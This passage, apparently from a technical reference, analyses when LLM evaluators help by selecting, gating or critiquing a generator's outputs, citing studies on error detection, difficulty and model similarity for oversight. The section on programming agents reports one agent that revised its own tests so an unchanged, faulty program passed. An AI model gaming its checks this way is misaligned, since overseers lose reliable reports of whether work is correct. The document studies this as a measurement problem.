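Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead gave different evaluators different weights. Their system, Weaver, estimates each evaluator's accuracy, largely without labelled answers, and combines their scores. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, it averaged 87.7% across several sets of reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model with much more training in reasoning. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the attempt with the highest Weaver score worked better than judges' verdicts on the MATH problems (86–93% against roughly 81%), but worse than a single verdict on GPQA (about 43% against 46–49%). *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scoring scales, repeated evaluation and separate criteria improve selection in longer tasks where agents use tools.

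None of these improvements helps when every attempt is wrong. Brown and colleagues ran the Pythia models, an older family with little training on code, 10,000 times on each problem in a competitive programming set and got no correct solutions. Better models have the same limit on harder tasks. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar counted 26 that none of 175 submitted systems had resolved. Even a perfect evaluator would reject every attempt at those tasks, so the generator has to produce something different.

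### The arithmetic of revision

In critique and revision, the evaluator's comments can correct an error that every attempt shares. Brown and colleagues suggested feedback as a way to improve on independent attempts, but noted that each attempt would then take more compute.

Revision can also damage a correct answer, so its value needs a different calculation. The formula here is this reference's own accounting, not a published result. Let f be the probability that the generator fixes an error once the evaluator has detected it, and let b be the probability that the process turns a correct output into a wrong one. Then one round changes the share of correct outputs by:

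Net change = (1 − p)Df − pb

The first term counts the repairs. A share 1 − p of the outputs is wrong, the evaluator detects a fraction D of those, and the generator fixes a fraction f of what the evaluator detects. The second term counts the damage. Setting the two equal gives the pass rate at which revision stops helping:

Break-even p = Df / (Df + b)

Suppose the process repairs 30% of wrong outputs, so that Df is 0.3, and breaks 3% of correct ones. A wrong output is then ten times as likely to be repaired as a correct one is to be broken, so revision raises the pass rate as long as there are fewer than ten correct outputs for every wrong one. The break-even point is a pass rate of about 91% before revision.

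| Pass rate before revision | Repaired | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 points | 0 points | +30 points |
| 50% | 15 points | 1.5 points | +13.5 points |
| 90% | 3 points | 2.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 2.9 points | −1.4 points |

Selection adds nothing at a pass rate of 0%, where revision has the most outputs to fix. At 95%, selection still helps a little if the evaluator does better than chance and the generator can keep trying, but revision with these rates makes the results worse. An evaluator can therefore be good enough to choose among a strong generator's outputs and still be poor at correcting them.

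The break-even pass rate also falls when errors become harder to detect. If the generator fixes half of the detected errors and b stays at 3%, break-even is a pass rate of 92% when the evaluator detects 68% of errors, and 74% when it detects 17%. A stronger generator can therefore exceed break-even more easily if its errors are harder to detect, because its own pass rate rises while the break-even rate falls.

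The calculation assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that there is one round of revision, and that the system delivers the revised version without comparing it with the original. It ignores cost and treats D, f and b as the same for every task. This raises the averaging problem again, because the evaluator may find easy errors that the generator would fix anyway and miss all the hard ones. A builder needs new rates for a second round, because the remaining errors are those that the evaluator missed, the generator failed to fix, or the first round introduced.

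The value of b needs particular care because it usually depends on both the evaluator objecting to a correct output and the generator spoiling that output in response. If T is 90%, the evaluator objects to one correct output in ten, and a b of 3% means that the generator spoils three in ten of those. A builder can lower b by making the evaluator less likely to object, which also lowers D, or by telling the generator that it may reject a comment it can show to be mistaken. The builder can also keep the original and have an evaluator choose between the two versions, although that evaluator will sometimes choose the wrong one.

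## Finding out whether the task is at the edge of what the generator can do

All of these calculations start from the pass rate, which a builder can measure before there is an evaluator. The builder only has to run the generator several times on the same task without help and count how often it succeeds.

### Sorting tasks by repeated attempts

A few dozen real tasks with known answers are enough for this test, for instance requests that staff have already handled by hand. The generator should attempt each task at least eight times, starting afresh each time, with the instructions and tools it will have in real use. A person or a trustworthy executable check then marks the results. The evaluator being considered shouldn't mark them, because its mistakes would distort the pass rate.

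With sixteen attempts per task, the counts might sort the tasks like this:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Group | What selection or a gate can add | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or 16 | Reliably done | Little, because there are few errors to remove | No evaluator, unless a single error is very expensive |
| 2 to 14 | Sometimes done | Potentially a lot, if the evaluator can recognise the errors | Test an evaluator |
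| 0 or 1 | Almost never done | Little, because there is hardly anything correct to accept | A better generator, more information or a smaller task |

The cut-offs are only a rule of thumb, since the acceptable error rate depends on the task. Fifteen correct answers out of sixteen may be enough for draft headlines but far too few for bank transfers.

Small samples also make these boundaries uncertain. A generator with a pass rate of 31% will fail eight times in a row about one time in twenty, and one with a pass rate of 69% will succeed eight times in a row equally often. With 64 attempts, the corresponding pass rates are about 5% and 95%. Iyengar's planning method, which uses 8 to 64 marked attempts per task, combines each task's count with the spread of pass rates across all the tasks. Eight failures are therefore weaker evidence that a task is impossible if the generator solves most of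 the others about half the time.

The average pass rate can't replace this sorting, because it hides tasks like the 44 competition problems that the small Llama model almost never solved. Using another generator may not help with these tasks. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between that model's pass rates on individual problems and those of Gemma-7B, a model from another developer, so the two mostly failed on the same problems.

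For a long build, sixteen runs may cost too much, and a whole application is rarely just right or wrong. It makes more sense to list the features, do a few runs, and count how many runs get each feature working. For example, a single verdict on Opus 4.6's music program would not have shown that the record button was broken.

When nobody knows the right answers, disagreement among the attempts can serve as a rough substitute for the pass rate. Zhou and colleagues drew eight answers to each problem from a small model and calculated their entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread, as a fraction of its largest possible value. Eight identical answers score 0 and eight different ones score 1. If eight attempts at the kennel problem gave 147 four times, 56 twice and 49 twice, the score would be 0.5. The study's main findings about difficulty held up when this estimate replaced the true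 pass rates. But eight attempts that all gave the same wrong answer would also score 0 and make the problem look easy, so it is still worth checking a few of the unanimous cases by hand.

### How difficulty changes the evaluator's verdicts

Once you have found tasks that the generator sometimes gets right, the evaluator still has to tell the right attempts from the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues measured how well evaluators do this on problems of varying difficulty. They used GPT-4o and fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and evaluator. Twelve existing test sets supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that required reasoning about text. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by its average pass rate across all fifteen models. The evaluators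 then judged eight solutions per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible.

Evaluators' error detection rate showed no consistent trend with difficulty, but they accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems. The main reason seems to be that evaluators often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob chooses from are the colour Alice moved. A 3-billion-parameter model got this right, but GPT-4o, as evaluator, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

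An evaluator that judges answers by comparing them with its own can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the evaluator always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own, so its true positive rate is 0%. It also accepts about half of the wrong answers, the ones where the generator picked the same wrong option, so its error detection rate is about 50%.

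Evaluators are more lenient on easy tasks, so a test that pools easy and hard tasks can overstate how well they tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Iyengar found this with a model that scored proposed fixes to real software issues. Across all the issues, a correct fix outscored a wrong one 79% of the time. When both fixes were for the same issue, which is the comparison a selection system has to make, the correct fix scored higher 75% of the time.

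### Why a stronger generator's errors are harder to catch

The generator's ability affected the error detection rate. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. These are the two error detection rates in the earlier table. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once, so the drop doesn't simply reflect a different mix of problems.

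Weak generators make errors that are visible in the solution itself. One problem was to find the probability that two numbers, each drawn at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that the sum is odd if exactly one of the numbers is 2, but then counted that case among the even sums and gave the probability as 100%. An evaluator can reject this solution without having the correct answer, 13/18, because the solution contradicts itself.

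A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there. The result is wrong but coherent, so an evaluator that only checks whether each step follows from the last won't find the mistake. To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers. These errors were less common in solutions from stronger generators, which supports the explanation, although GPT-4.1-mini is a fairly small model and may have miscounted.

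### The gains are largest in the middle

With GPT-4o as the evaluator, filtering helped weak and medium generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind the larger Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o filtered the solutions from both. Filtering closed less of the gap over the full sets of problems, usually 30–50% of the difference between a weaker and a stronger generator.

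On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% after GPT-4o filtered its answers. GPT-4o scored 95.2% when it solved the problems itself. It used an average of 193 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per prompt for checking, compared with 482 for solving. That saving might appeal to a builder who already runs a small model cheaply, but the evaluator raised accuracy by only 1.6 points because the small model was already reliable on these problems.

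The gains shrank at both ends of the difficulty range. On the easiest and hardest mathematics problems, they were at most ten percentage points, whether the evaluator was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. With a strong generator, even the largest gain was only about ten points. Zhou and colleagues consider gains this small to have minimal practical value. That seems too harsh for easy problems, where there is little left to gain and the last few errors may have serious consequences. Small gains are more serious on hard problems. Evaluators that were better at solving problems were much better at judging solutions to problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems their accuracy levelled off at around 65%.

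Rajasekaran's rule that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the model does reliably therefore also needs an upper limit on difficulty. A task that the generator gets right once in a hundred attempts meets the rule's condition, but if the evaluator accepts half of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, fewer than 2% of the answers it accepts will be correct.

The limit is less strict for critique and revision, because revision can start from an incorrect attempt. Zhou and colleagues did not test this method. But an evaluator that has worked out 1/5 for the ball problem will steer the generator towards 1/5. Revision has a better chance on very hard tasks when the evaluator has something the generator lacked, such as a source document or the chance to click through the finished program.

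Sorting tasks by difficulty can also show where a smaller generator is good enough. Zhou and colleagues divided their problems in half and used the first half to measure how accurately Qwen3-32B judged solutions from three sizes of Gemma2. It was most accurate on solutions from the 2-billion-parameter model for easy problems, the 9-billion one for medium problems and the 27-billion one for hard problems. Matching generators to difficulty in this way gave good results on the second half for the computing power used. After filtering, the smaller generators did nearly as well as the larger ones on easier problems, but the largest still did better on hard problems.

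### Evidence from newer models

All the models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier. The main patterns also held in further tests with Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the study, and with two models that reason at length before answering. But the reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems, which the others had not done consistently. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with the leading models of 2026, but several studies have tested parts of it.

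On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that tests pass more of a stronger generator's wrong programs. For evaluators that give a score, Iyengar attributes this effect to the position of the acceptance threshold, so a threshold chosen for one generator may be too lenient for a better one.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to university-level proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, proved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of those at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, so by the sorting above, many of them may be near the edge of what it can do. When it evaluated proofs by various models, it accepted 78.9% of the valid ones and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% and rejected only 37.9%. Both did better than chance, and ordinary proofs would probably have been easier to judge, because the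 test set favoured plausible proofs on which an automatic checker had given conflicting verdicts. However, GPT-5.5's rejection rate for invalid proofs fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to agree with those of human experts. A correct rejection with a bad explanation is good enough when the evaluator only filters outputs, but it could lead the generator to fix the wrong step when revising.

The kinds of error also changed with the generator's strength here. Kong and colleagues compared 94 failed proofs from GPT-5.5 with 177 from a weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B. GPT-5.5 made far fewer reasoning errors (26 versus 81) and left far fewer arguments incomplete or badly connected (2 versus 18), but it misread the problem or started in the wrong direction almost as often (41 versus 48). This fits the idea that the more visible errors disappear first. It doesn't establish that the remaining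 errors are harder to detect, because most of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted contained errors of reasoning or structure, which it rarely makes itself.

The upper limit also shows up in newer models. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the hardest GPQA questions and defended each answer with three to five separate claims. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged the weakest claim and then accepted the answer, rejected it or asked again. It accepted the original answer on 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right, about 30 points better than on the remaining questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, answers accepted by weaker pairs of models were sometimes no more likely to be right than the other answers, or even less likely. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to evaluators that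 don't know enough about the subject.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

An evaluator can help more on one task than on another even when the generator has the same pass rate on both. Lu and colleagues found that evaluators helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems than on questions about everyday knowledge, social science and natural science.

A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check because every row, column and box must contain each digit once. In the 3SAT logic puzzles, the generator assigns true or false to a set of letters so that every clause in a list holds, and the evaluator can check the clauses one at a time. As these puzzles grow, solving them can take exponentially longer while checking stays quick, and Lu and colleagues cite this as the reason for the larger gains. But their puzzles were too small for this to matter much, since the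 Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells and the eight letters in the 3SAT puzzles allow only 256 combinations. A more likely advantage at this size is that checking consists of short, separate steps, and a single failed step proves the answer wrong.

Many mathematics problems also let the evaluator check an answer without solving the problem again. If the generator says that a kennel with three shepherds and two bulldogs needs 147 kilograms of food for a week, the evaluator can divide by seven and check whether 21 kilograms would feed the dogs for a day. Multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers, offers no obvious shortcut of this kind, so the evaluator will probably repeat the multiplication. To check an answer to a natural science question, the evaluator needs much the same knowledge as the generator needed to answer it.

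Tasks with higher average pass rates also gained more when a different model did the checking. The formula puts the largest gain at a pass rate below 50%, but it holds the evaluator's rates fixed. The trend is compatible with the formula because models can usually also judge the tasks that most of them can do. The trend is based on only nine sets of tasks, and one of them, the AIME mathematics competition, didn't fit it.

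Checking an answer about a medical image can amount to solving the problem again, and models often accept their own errors when it does. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small image-reading models on questions such as which side of the body a finding is on. In a fresh context, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Hiding the first answer and asking the question again didn't help much, because the new answer repeated or agreed with the original error in 79.0% of cases.

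Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. When the second answer differed from the first, they had the model identify what visible detail would distinguish the two, then check the image for only that detail. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. At those rates, the check overturns more right answers than wrong ones if the accepted answers include more than about two right answers for every wrong one.

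Work that software can test can still be hard to check if a model has to write the test. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write executable checks for the work of AI agents. Every model was better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. On average, their checks accepted 79.2% of valid work when the task was to call software tools, but only 40.2% when it was to write code. Presumably the checks didn't allow for all the ways to write a correct program.

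### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

An evaluator may still help with facts, despite the result for knowledge questions. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a model may judge better than it produces. Some problems take less computation to check than to solve. In matters of taste, a model may prefer work that it couldn't have made, which is presumably what Rajasekaran relied on for web design. With facts, a model may recognize an answer that it couldn't recall, as when somebody can't think of a name but knows it on hearing it.

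To see how this difference arises, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could produce them. With more training, most of the models could do both and the gap closed. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts much faster than the ability to confirm them. An evaluator can therefore help with a fact that the model has seen in training often enough to recognise but not to recall, and it can't help with one that the model has hardly seen.

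GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. They produced and recognised well-documented facts, such as recent stock index prices, but neither was fully reliable on lottery numbers from any year. Basketball scores from around 2013 fell in between. GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% and rejected an altered one 88%. More reasoning effort did little to improve its recall or its overall accuracy as a judge.

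This doesn't necessarily conflict with the small gains that Lu and colleagues found. Their knowledge questions came from multiple-choice tests, where the generator and the evaluator both only have to recognise the right answer among the options. When the generator has to produce a basketball score without any options, a check has more room to help.

Facts that change cause a different problem. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models with a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one too. Similarly, on questions about the American singles chart, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting another random song from the top ten. An evaluator that works from memory is therefore a poor safeguard against outdated prices, job titles or laws.

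If the basketball rates applied to GPT-5.4's own answers, the formula would give a gain of 37 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the researchers, not the model, chose the incorrect scores, and the model may find its own incorrect scores more plausible. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mostly mathematical paper, argues more generally that an evaluator can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. A builder should therefore measure the error detection rate on the generator's own mistakes, and can use the failed attempts from sorting the tasks to do so.

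## Choosing the model that evaluates

Using the same model as both generator and evaluator is the most convenient choice, since the builder already has access to the model and knows what it costs. It is also the choice most likely to give the evaluator the same weaknesses as the generator. The other options are another model from the same family, a model from another developer, and a model that is larger or smaller than the generator.

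### The same model twice

Jin and colleagues tested whether models are especially lenient towards their own errors. Each of their six small image-reading models judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and with no sign of which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing its errors were to any evaluator, they found that the odds of a model accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the error was its own. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of comparable errors of its own. Whatever led the model to the wrong answer probably also makes that answer look right when the model checks it.

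Programming agents have the same problem when they write their own tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined failed programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate, for example, how a structure bends under load. One program passed all of the agent's own tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. In another case, the agent revised its tests and left the program unchanged. The program then passed the revised tests but failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

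When an agent lets a wrong result through, it has usually tried to check it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents working through a computer's command line tried to check their results more than 99% of the time, but many wrong results still got through.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the checks that models make while working on an answer. They had GPT-5 label every step in the written reasoning of four models on competition mathematics. In many cases, about a third of the steps were comments on the reasoning itself, such as doubts about an approach. With Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of those comments were rechecks of an earlier result, and 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed it.

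That figure alone doesn't show that the checks are useless. If nine intermediate results in ten are right, a perfect check will confirm nine in ten, and the labels don't separate correct confirmations from missed errors. Long and colleagues found better evidence of waste when they stopped some of the checks. Their software compared each new recheck with a store of earlier ones and, if similar checks had rarely found anything, prompted the model to move on. The models then wrote up to 20.3% less, with about the same accuracy.

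The generator made these checks within its own reasoning, so they can't measure what a separate evaluator would add. They suggest why a second pass by the same model might add little, since a model trained to reason at length has often already made the same check.

### Another family, or just a different model

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of tasks. Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked other models in its family, and largest when it checked models from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families in the study, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. More accurate models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family than less accurate models did, but slightly fewer from other families.

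Part of this pattern would appear even if family made no difference. When a strong model checks its own answers, the errors are few and hard to detect because the generator is also strong. The answers it checks from other families come from models that are weaker on average. Lu and colleagues averaged over all the generators in each group without matching them for ability, so their comparison can't fully separate the effect of family from that of strength.

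They also measured how alike two models' solutions were. They put each written solution through an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. For every problem they calculated the cosine of the angle between the two models' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average over all problems was the pair's similarity score:

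Similarity = average over problems of (g · e) / (|g| |e|)

Here g is the vector for the generator's solution, and e is the vector for the evaluator's own solution to the same problem. The evaluator accepted more of the generator's wrong answers when the two models were more similar, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

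A second measure, based on the probability the evaluator assigned to the generator's text, supported the same conclusion across model families. But both measures respond to wording and layout as well as reasoning. Two solutions that differ only in one wrong digit could have nearly identical vectors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by the answers that models choose. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will pick the same option on about 81% of multiple-choice questions by chance, simply because both are usually right. Their measure, called CAPA, counts only agreement beyond that:

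CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is 9/19, or about 0.47. A score of 0 means they agree no more than their accuracy would predict. Two models that pick different wrong options count as disagreeing. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). In general, judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Some of this preference is justified, because a good model will resemble a good judge. But after Goel and colleagues controlled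 for accuracy, every judge's scores still correlated with similarity, at between 0.35 and 0.65.

A judge's score rises whether it accepts more right answers or more wrong ones, so this result alone doesn't show that similar judges miss more errors. Together with Lu and colleagues' finding about wrong answers, it makes a fairly good case that similarity matters independently of the generator's strength.

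The developer's name is a poor guide to how similar two models are. The "DeepSeek" models in Lu and colleagues' study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some of the pairs counted as different families share an origin. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the errors of 15 small models on questions requiring a rough numerical estimate. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two attempts by the same model and 0.59 for two different models. Models from the same family did not make measurably more similar errors than models from different families.

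The best choice of evaluator also depends on the kind of work. In Song's test with planted errors, Claude Opus 4.6 had generated all the material. On code, a fresh session of the same model had an F1 score of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 did better, with 42.1% compared with 24.5% for the same model. Reviewers from other developers also wrongly reported that some tools or features connected with the generator did not exist. These reports made up about 7% of their false alarms, according to an unaudited keyword count. They probably reflect gaps in what the reviewers had learned, so it makes sense to give an outside reviewer current documentation for any new product the work mentions.

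### When the generator is already the strongest model

A builder who already uses the best available model can't get a more capable evaluator, and a similarly capable model from another developer may be less independent than it seems. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained only a little of this trend. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the test used only multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found strongly related errors in forecasting, with pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions about future events. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

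The builder therefore has to choose between the same model, a weaker one, and a rival model that probably makes many of the same mistakes. The most useful evidence comes from *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026). Coding agents had to move whole software projects to a new programming language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the software did. Of 520 attempts, 88 completed the move and passed all of the benchmark's fixed tests. Six evaluators then had an hour each to find something the tests had missed. An evaluator could reject a submission only by producing a test that passed on the original software and failed three times in a row on the new version.

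Two of the evaluators were Claude Opus 5, also the best generator in the study, and they broke 55.7% and 53.4% of the submissions. The other four, all weaker models, broke between 21.6% and 26.1%. The two Opus evaluators had different instructions and effort settings, but this made little difference compared with the choice of model.

Over all six evaluators, work from an evaluator's own family was broken at almost the same rate (33.9%) as work from others (34.3%). The Opus evaluators broke 40.8% of the submissions by Opus and 65.0% of the rest, but probably because the submissions by Opus were harder to break, not because the evaluators were lenient. The four weaker evaluators had a similar gap, breaking 17.1% of the submissions by Opus and 29.1% of the rest.

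A fresh copy of the strongest model found real faults in two fifths of the same model's submissions, which had already passed thousands of tests. This result is much more encouraging than the one for medical images. The difference may be that an evaluator with both versions of a program can run them and compare their behavior, whereas a model that looks at an image again gets no new information. Requiring a working test prevents false alarms, but it can't make an evaluator notice a fault it would otherwise overlook.

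The weaker evaluators were still of some use. Four submissions failed only because a weaker evaluator found a fault that the other five had missed. Nobody knows how many faults all six missed, so the percentages are not error detection rates.

### Larger or smaller than the generator

Song and colleagues, who defined the generation-verification gap, varied the sizes of the generator and the evaluator separately, always pairing models from the same family. The evaluator reasoned about each solution to a school mathematics problem and scored it from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded the solutions with low scores. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models (B stands for billion parameters).

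| Generator | 0.5B evaluator | 1.5B evaluator | 7B evaluator | 72B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +21.6 |
| 1.5B | +0.1 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

The gap grows with the evaluator's size in every row and, with one small exception, shrinks as the generator gets larger. The smallest evaluator made the largest generator's results worse. Llama-2 models followed the same general pattern, with a few more exceptions. The large gain of 21.6 points requires a 72B model to read every answer, and anyone considering that setup should first check what it would cost to have the same model write the answers.

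All of these are old base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Size is also only a rough measure of ability. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at checking their own work.

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, got a very different result for evaluators that write comments. They used a generator to write an answer, a critic to comment on it, and a reviser to rewrite it. They varied the size of one of the three, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with Qwen3, and kept the other two at the largest size. The table gives the difference between the best and worst results, in percentage points.

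| Task | Varying the generator | Varying the critic | Varying the reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |

The critic's size mattered less than the generator's or the reviser's on every task, including a story-writing task scored on a different scale. This also held for Gemma 3 models, although with them the generator's size mattered more than the reviser's on three of the five tasks. Even the 0.6B critic was better than none. On meeting planning, it improved the result by an average of 9.7 points across generators of different sizes and 10.3 points across revisers. These gains are over a reviser that rewrote the answer without comments, not over the first answer, so the extra rewriting can't explain them.

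The critic's size did make some difference. On meeting planning, scores with the best and worst critics differed by nine points, nearly as much as the gain from adding the small critic.

Yang and colleagues read a sample of the critiques to find out why size mattered so little. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's comments and 70% of the large critic's were free of misleading advice. The large critic differed mainly in finding more errors. In one planning task, the user had to meet Ronald for 75 minutes and could not meet Nancy before 11:15. The draft gave Ronald 60 minutes and scheduled Nancy for 10:50. Both critics pointed out that Ronald's meeting was too short, but only the large one pointed out that Nancy's was too early.

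Small revisers made many answers worse. In 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revised answers were worse on average than the originals. Yang and colleagues examined 50 answers that the 0.6B reviser had spoiled. In 41 of them, the reviser damaged correct parts of the answer while acting on a critique that was not misleading. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32B reviser ignored.

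Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, had less success with a small critic. Wang trained a generator to write reasoning in the style of a particular model family, and a critic to tell the imitations from genuine examples. The plan relied on a smaller model to judge a larger one. Within a few hundred training steps, the small critic had learned shortcuts. It did well on examples it had not seen, but the generator could not learn from its judgments. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator.

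This is one engineer's experience, with no figures for the failed attempt, and the critic judged whether reasoning looked genuine, not whether it was correct. The two results can still be reconciled because the critics were used for different tasks. Yang and colleagues' critic only had to point to a possible fault, and a much larger reviser decided what to do about it. Its comment about Ronald was useful even though it missed Nancy. Wang's critic had to give a verdict reliable enough to train on, with no other model to correct it. A gate is closer to Wang's case, since the software acts on the verdict directly.

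Suppose, in an invented example, that a generator is right half the time and a weak evaluator flags 50% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. Used as a gate, the evaluator would raise the share of correct answers from 50% to about 55% among those it accepts. If the flagged answers instead went to a strong reviser that fixed 60% of the wrong ones and spoiled only 5% of the right ones, the formula for revision gives a gain of 14 percentage points. A weak reviser that fixed 20% and spoiled 40% would lower accuracy by three points.

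This explanation does not fully account for Hong and colleagues' results. Their evaluators also had to find only one fault, yet the stronger model did so twice as often. The faults were obscure, such as an extra space in a web request that sent it to the wrong part of the program. Yang and colleagues used only the easier planning problems and logic puzzles, where a small model can spot a meeting that is 15 minutes too short. A small critic is therefore more likely to help when the generator's errors are easy to see. Nobody seems to have tested one small model as both gate and critic on the same tasks.

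### Rules for choosing

A developer should test every candidate on the same mix of the generator's failed and successful attempts, and rank the candidates by predicted verifier gain. Lu and colleagues found that an evaluator's accuracy as a judge didn't reliably indicate how much it improved a generator. With 50 wrong outputs, the error detection rate may be off by as much as 14 points either way, so a small lead doesn't justify switching. The test should also give the models the same roles they will have in the finished system. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which reviews between Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked differently depending on which one was the reviewer.

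The candidates should include the generator's own model, run in a fresh context. In Song's test, no outside model did significantly better, and the cheapest one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored slightly lower. If the generator is the strongest model available, its own model is probably the best one to try first, provided the evaluator can run the work or otherwise prove its objections, as in Hong and colleagues' study.

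An evaluator used as a gate should be at least as good at the task as the generator. The negative numbers in Song and colleagues' table all come from small models judging much larger ones. Even a capable model may be an unreliable evaluator, though. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found no reliable code reviewer among the models it tested. For critique and revision, money may be better spent on the reviser than on the critic, because the reviser's size mattered more on all of Yang and colleagues' tasks.

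If two candidates are equally capable, the better choice is the one whose mistakes differ more from the generator's. A builder can check this by having each candidate attempt the tasks and counting how often it gives the same wrong answer as the generator. The evidence comes from voting among models, but it should carry over to evaluation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models picked for diversity with equally capable groups, and the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks.

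When there is money for two reviews, it is worth trying two different models. In Song's test, two reviews by the generator's model found 64 planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. Some of that advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 145 errors Song could use for this comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference.

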